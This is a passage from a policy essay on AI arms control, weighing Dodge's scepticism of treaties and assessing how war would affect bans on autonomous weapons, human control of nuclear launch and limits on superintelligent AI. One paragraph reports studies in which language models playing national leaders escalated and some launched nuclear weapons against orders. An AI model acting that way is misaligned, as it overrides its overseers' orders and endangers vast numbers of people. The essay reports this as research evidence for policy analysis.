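Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that the United States would probably be safer without traditional arms treaties. She draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. In his view, the hostility that makes governments want limits also prevents them from agreeing to any that matter, and once relations improve, they no longer need limits.

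Dodge adds that treaties hurt the side that obeys them. Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles from the day it was signed, she writes, and democracies are slow to punish cheating because their leaders don't want to admit that a deal has failed. She complains that the United States has observed a complete nuclear test ban that its Senate rejected, while Russia and China have not observed it. She sees no reason to rush into new talks. When Washington negotiates, she wants a separate team of officials to challenge its assumptions about the other side.

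Lippert's finding that rivals in Europe signed most of their agreements in optimistic periods supports part of this argument. But the history of compliance is more mixed than Dodge suggests. She accuses Germany of breaking the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty, but Germany was not a party to it. Japan built some cruisers over the permitted size, but it gave notice before leaving the treaty and did not start building its giant battleships until the limits had lapsed. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship and a bitter enemy, kept to most of the limits in SALT II for years although the treaty never entered into force.

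Waiting is also riskier with AI than with warheads. If governments postpone a missile limit for five years, it will still cover the same kind of weapon, but in five years AI may have spread so widely that a limit agreed by a few governments no longer works. However, Dodge's warning about cheating applies strongly to any rule on software, and supporters of such rules have not answered it.

### What a war would do to three possible agreements

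Past cases suggest asking how useful a weapon is to armies, whether rivals can check on each other, which governments have to agree, and whether a text exists. The answers differ greatly among three proposed AI agreements.

| | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human control of nuclear launch | Limits on developing superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to armies | High and rising | Low, since leaders want to keep the decision | None yet, but governments expect a great deal |
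| Can rivals check? | Hardly, because the difference is in the software | No | Partly, through chips and power supplies |
| Who must agree | Any group of states for a treaty, but Russia, the United States and China to bind the main makers | The nine nuclear powers | The United States and China first |
| Text | Partial draft in Geneva | A short statement that the United States, Britain, France and China have affirmed | None that governments have accepted |

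Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to forbid autonomous weapons that target people and regulate others, such as drones that hunt tanks or radars. The mine ban treaty makes a similar distinction, leaving anti-tank mines legal. This distinction would be very hard to maintain in an active war. Soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, and jamming gives both armies a reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states could ban all small armed drones, whose size anyone can see, instead of trying to inspect their software, but neither Russia nor Ukraine could now fight without such drones.

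A war would do less harm to a treaty among states at peace, although countries that expected an invasion would probably stay out. After the war, evidence of a massacre might speed up such a treaty, as the bomblets in Lebanon sped up the ban on cluster munitions. But investigators would have to prove that a machine had chosen the victims, and the attacker could say that an officer had approved the strike.

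**Human control of nuclear launch.** This agreement has the best prospects of the three because it requires so little. Biden and Xi made their statement while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, so a war elsewhere does not seem much of an obstacle. Russia might be willing to join. Although the Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, that system reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

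A war between nuclear powers would be a much harder test of the promise. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would have a reason to hand more of the decision to machines, and Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary could not observe whether it had. The promise also covers only the final decision, while AI may influence everything that leads up to it. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's 2022 plan to connect its command networks, in which AI would help commanders sort information, also covers nuclear communications. They describe simulated crises in which five language models played national leaders, and all five tended to escalate. In later tests, some models launched nuclear weapons against orders. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

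Maas doubts that promises of human control are worth much. He argues that complex military systems are prone to accidents that nobody in charge can foresee or prevent. A leader with six minutes to decide, relying on a software-written summary, would be in control only in a very limited sense. A near miss caused by a false warning might persuade governments to extend the promise of human control to warning systems, much as slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis persuaded Washington and Moscow to set up the hotline.

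**Limits on superintelligent AI.** Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September covers AI in general, although the US calls it a "super intelligence" dialogue.

Superintelligence may be harder to limit than missiles were in 1972, even though no army is using it in a war. Governments would be giving up a possible future advantage, and nobody knows how large it would be. Daley considers a weaker agreement, under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors watch it. He thinks this could work only if neither country expected a lead in AI to become permanent, because a country that did would not want to warn its rival. ChinaTalk makes a similar point about the 1970s, when serious talks began only after the Soviet Union had nearly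 caught up, and calls it "absurd" to expect voluntary restraint before AI progress reaches a plateau.

The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty. Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and visible. But training methods keep improving, so a country could stay under a limit on computing and still build the AI systems the limit was meant to prevent.

A war between the United States and China would almost certainly end any such agreement. Each side could use the logs that proved compliance to identify the data centres that mattered most to the enemy's armed forces, and would want to destroy them. Some theorists already propose to keep the peace by threatening sabotage against any country that tries to dominate AI, an idea that Fujimoto and Benz compare to nuclear deterrence. In wartime neither side would have much reason to refrain from such attacks.

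Wars elsewhere would probably do less damage, judging by the SALT talks, although every war that shows the military value of AI makes governments less willing to slow down. An alarming accident with an AI system might help more than a war would, if it frightened both governments. But if either blamed the other, the accident could damage relations, as the U-2 affair did, instead of encouraging agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis did. According to the account ChinaTalk follows, Khrushchev was still ready to improve relations after his forces shot down the plane, until Eisenhower publicly flaunted America's ability to spy on him.
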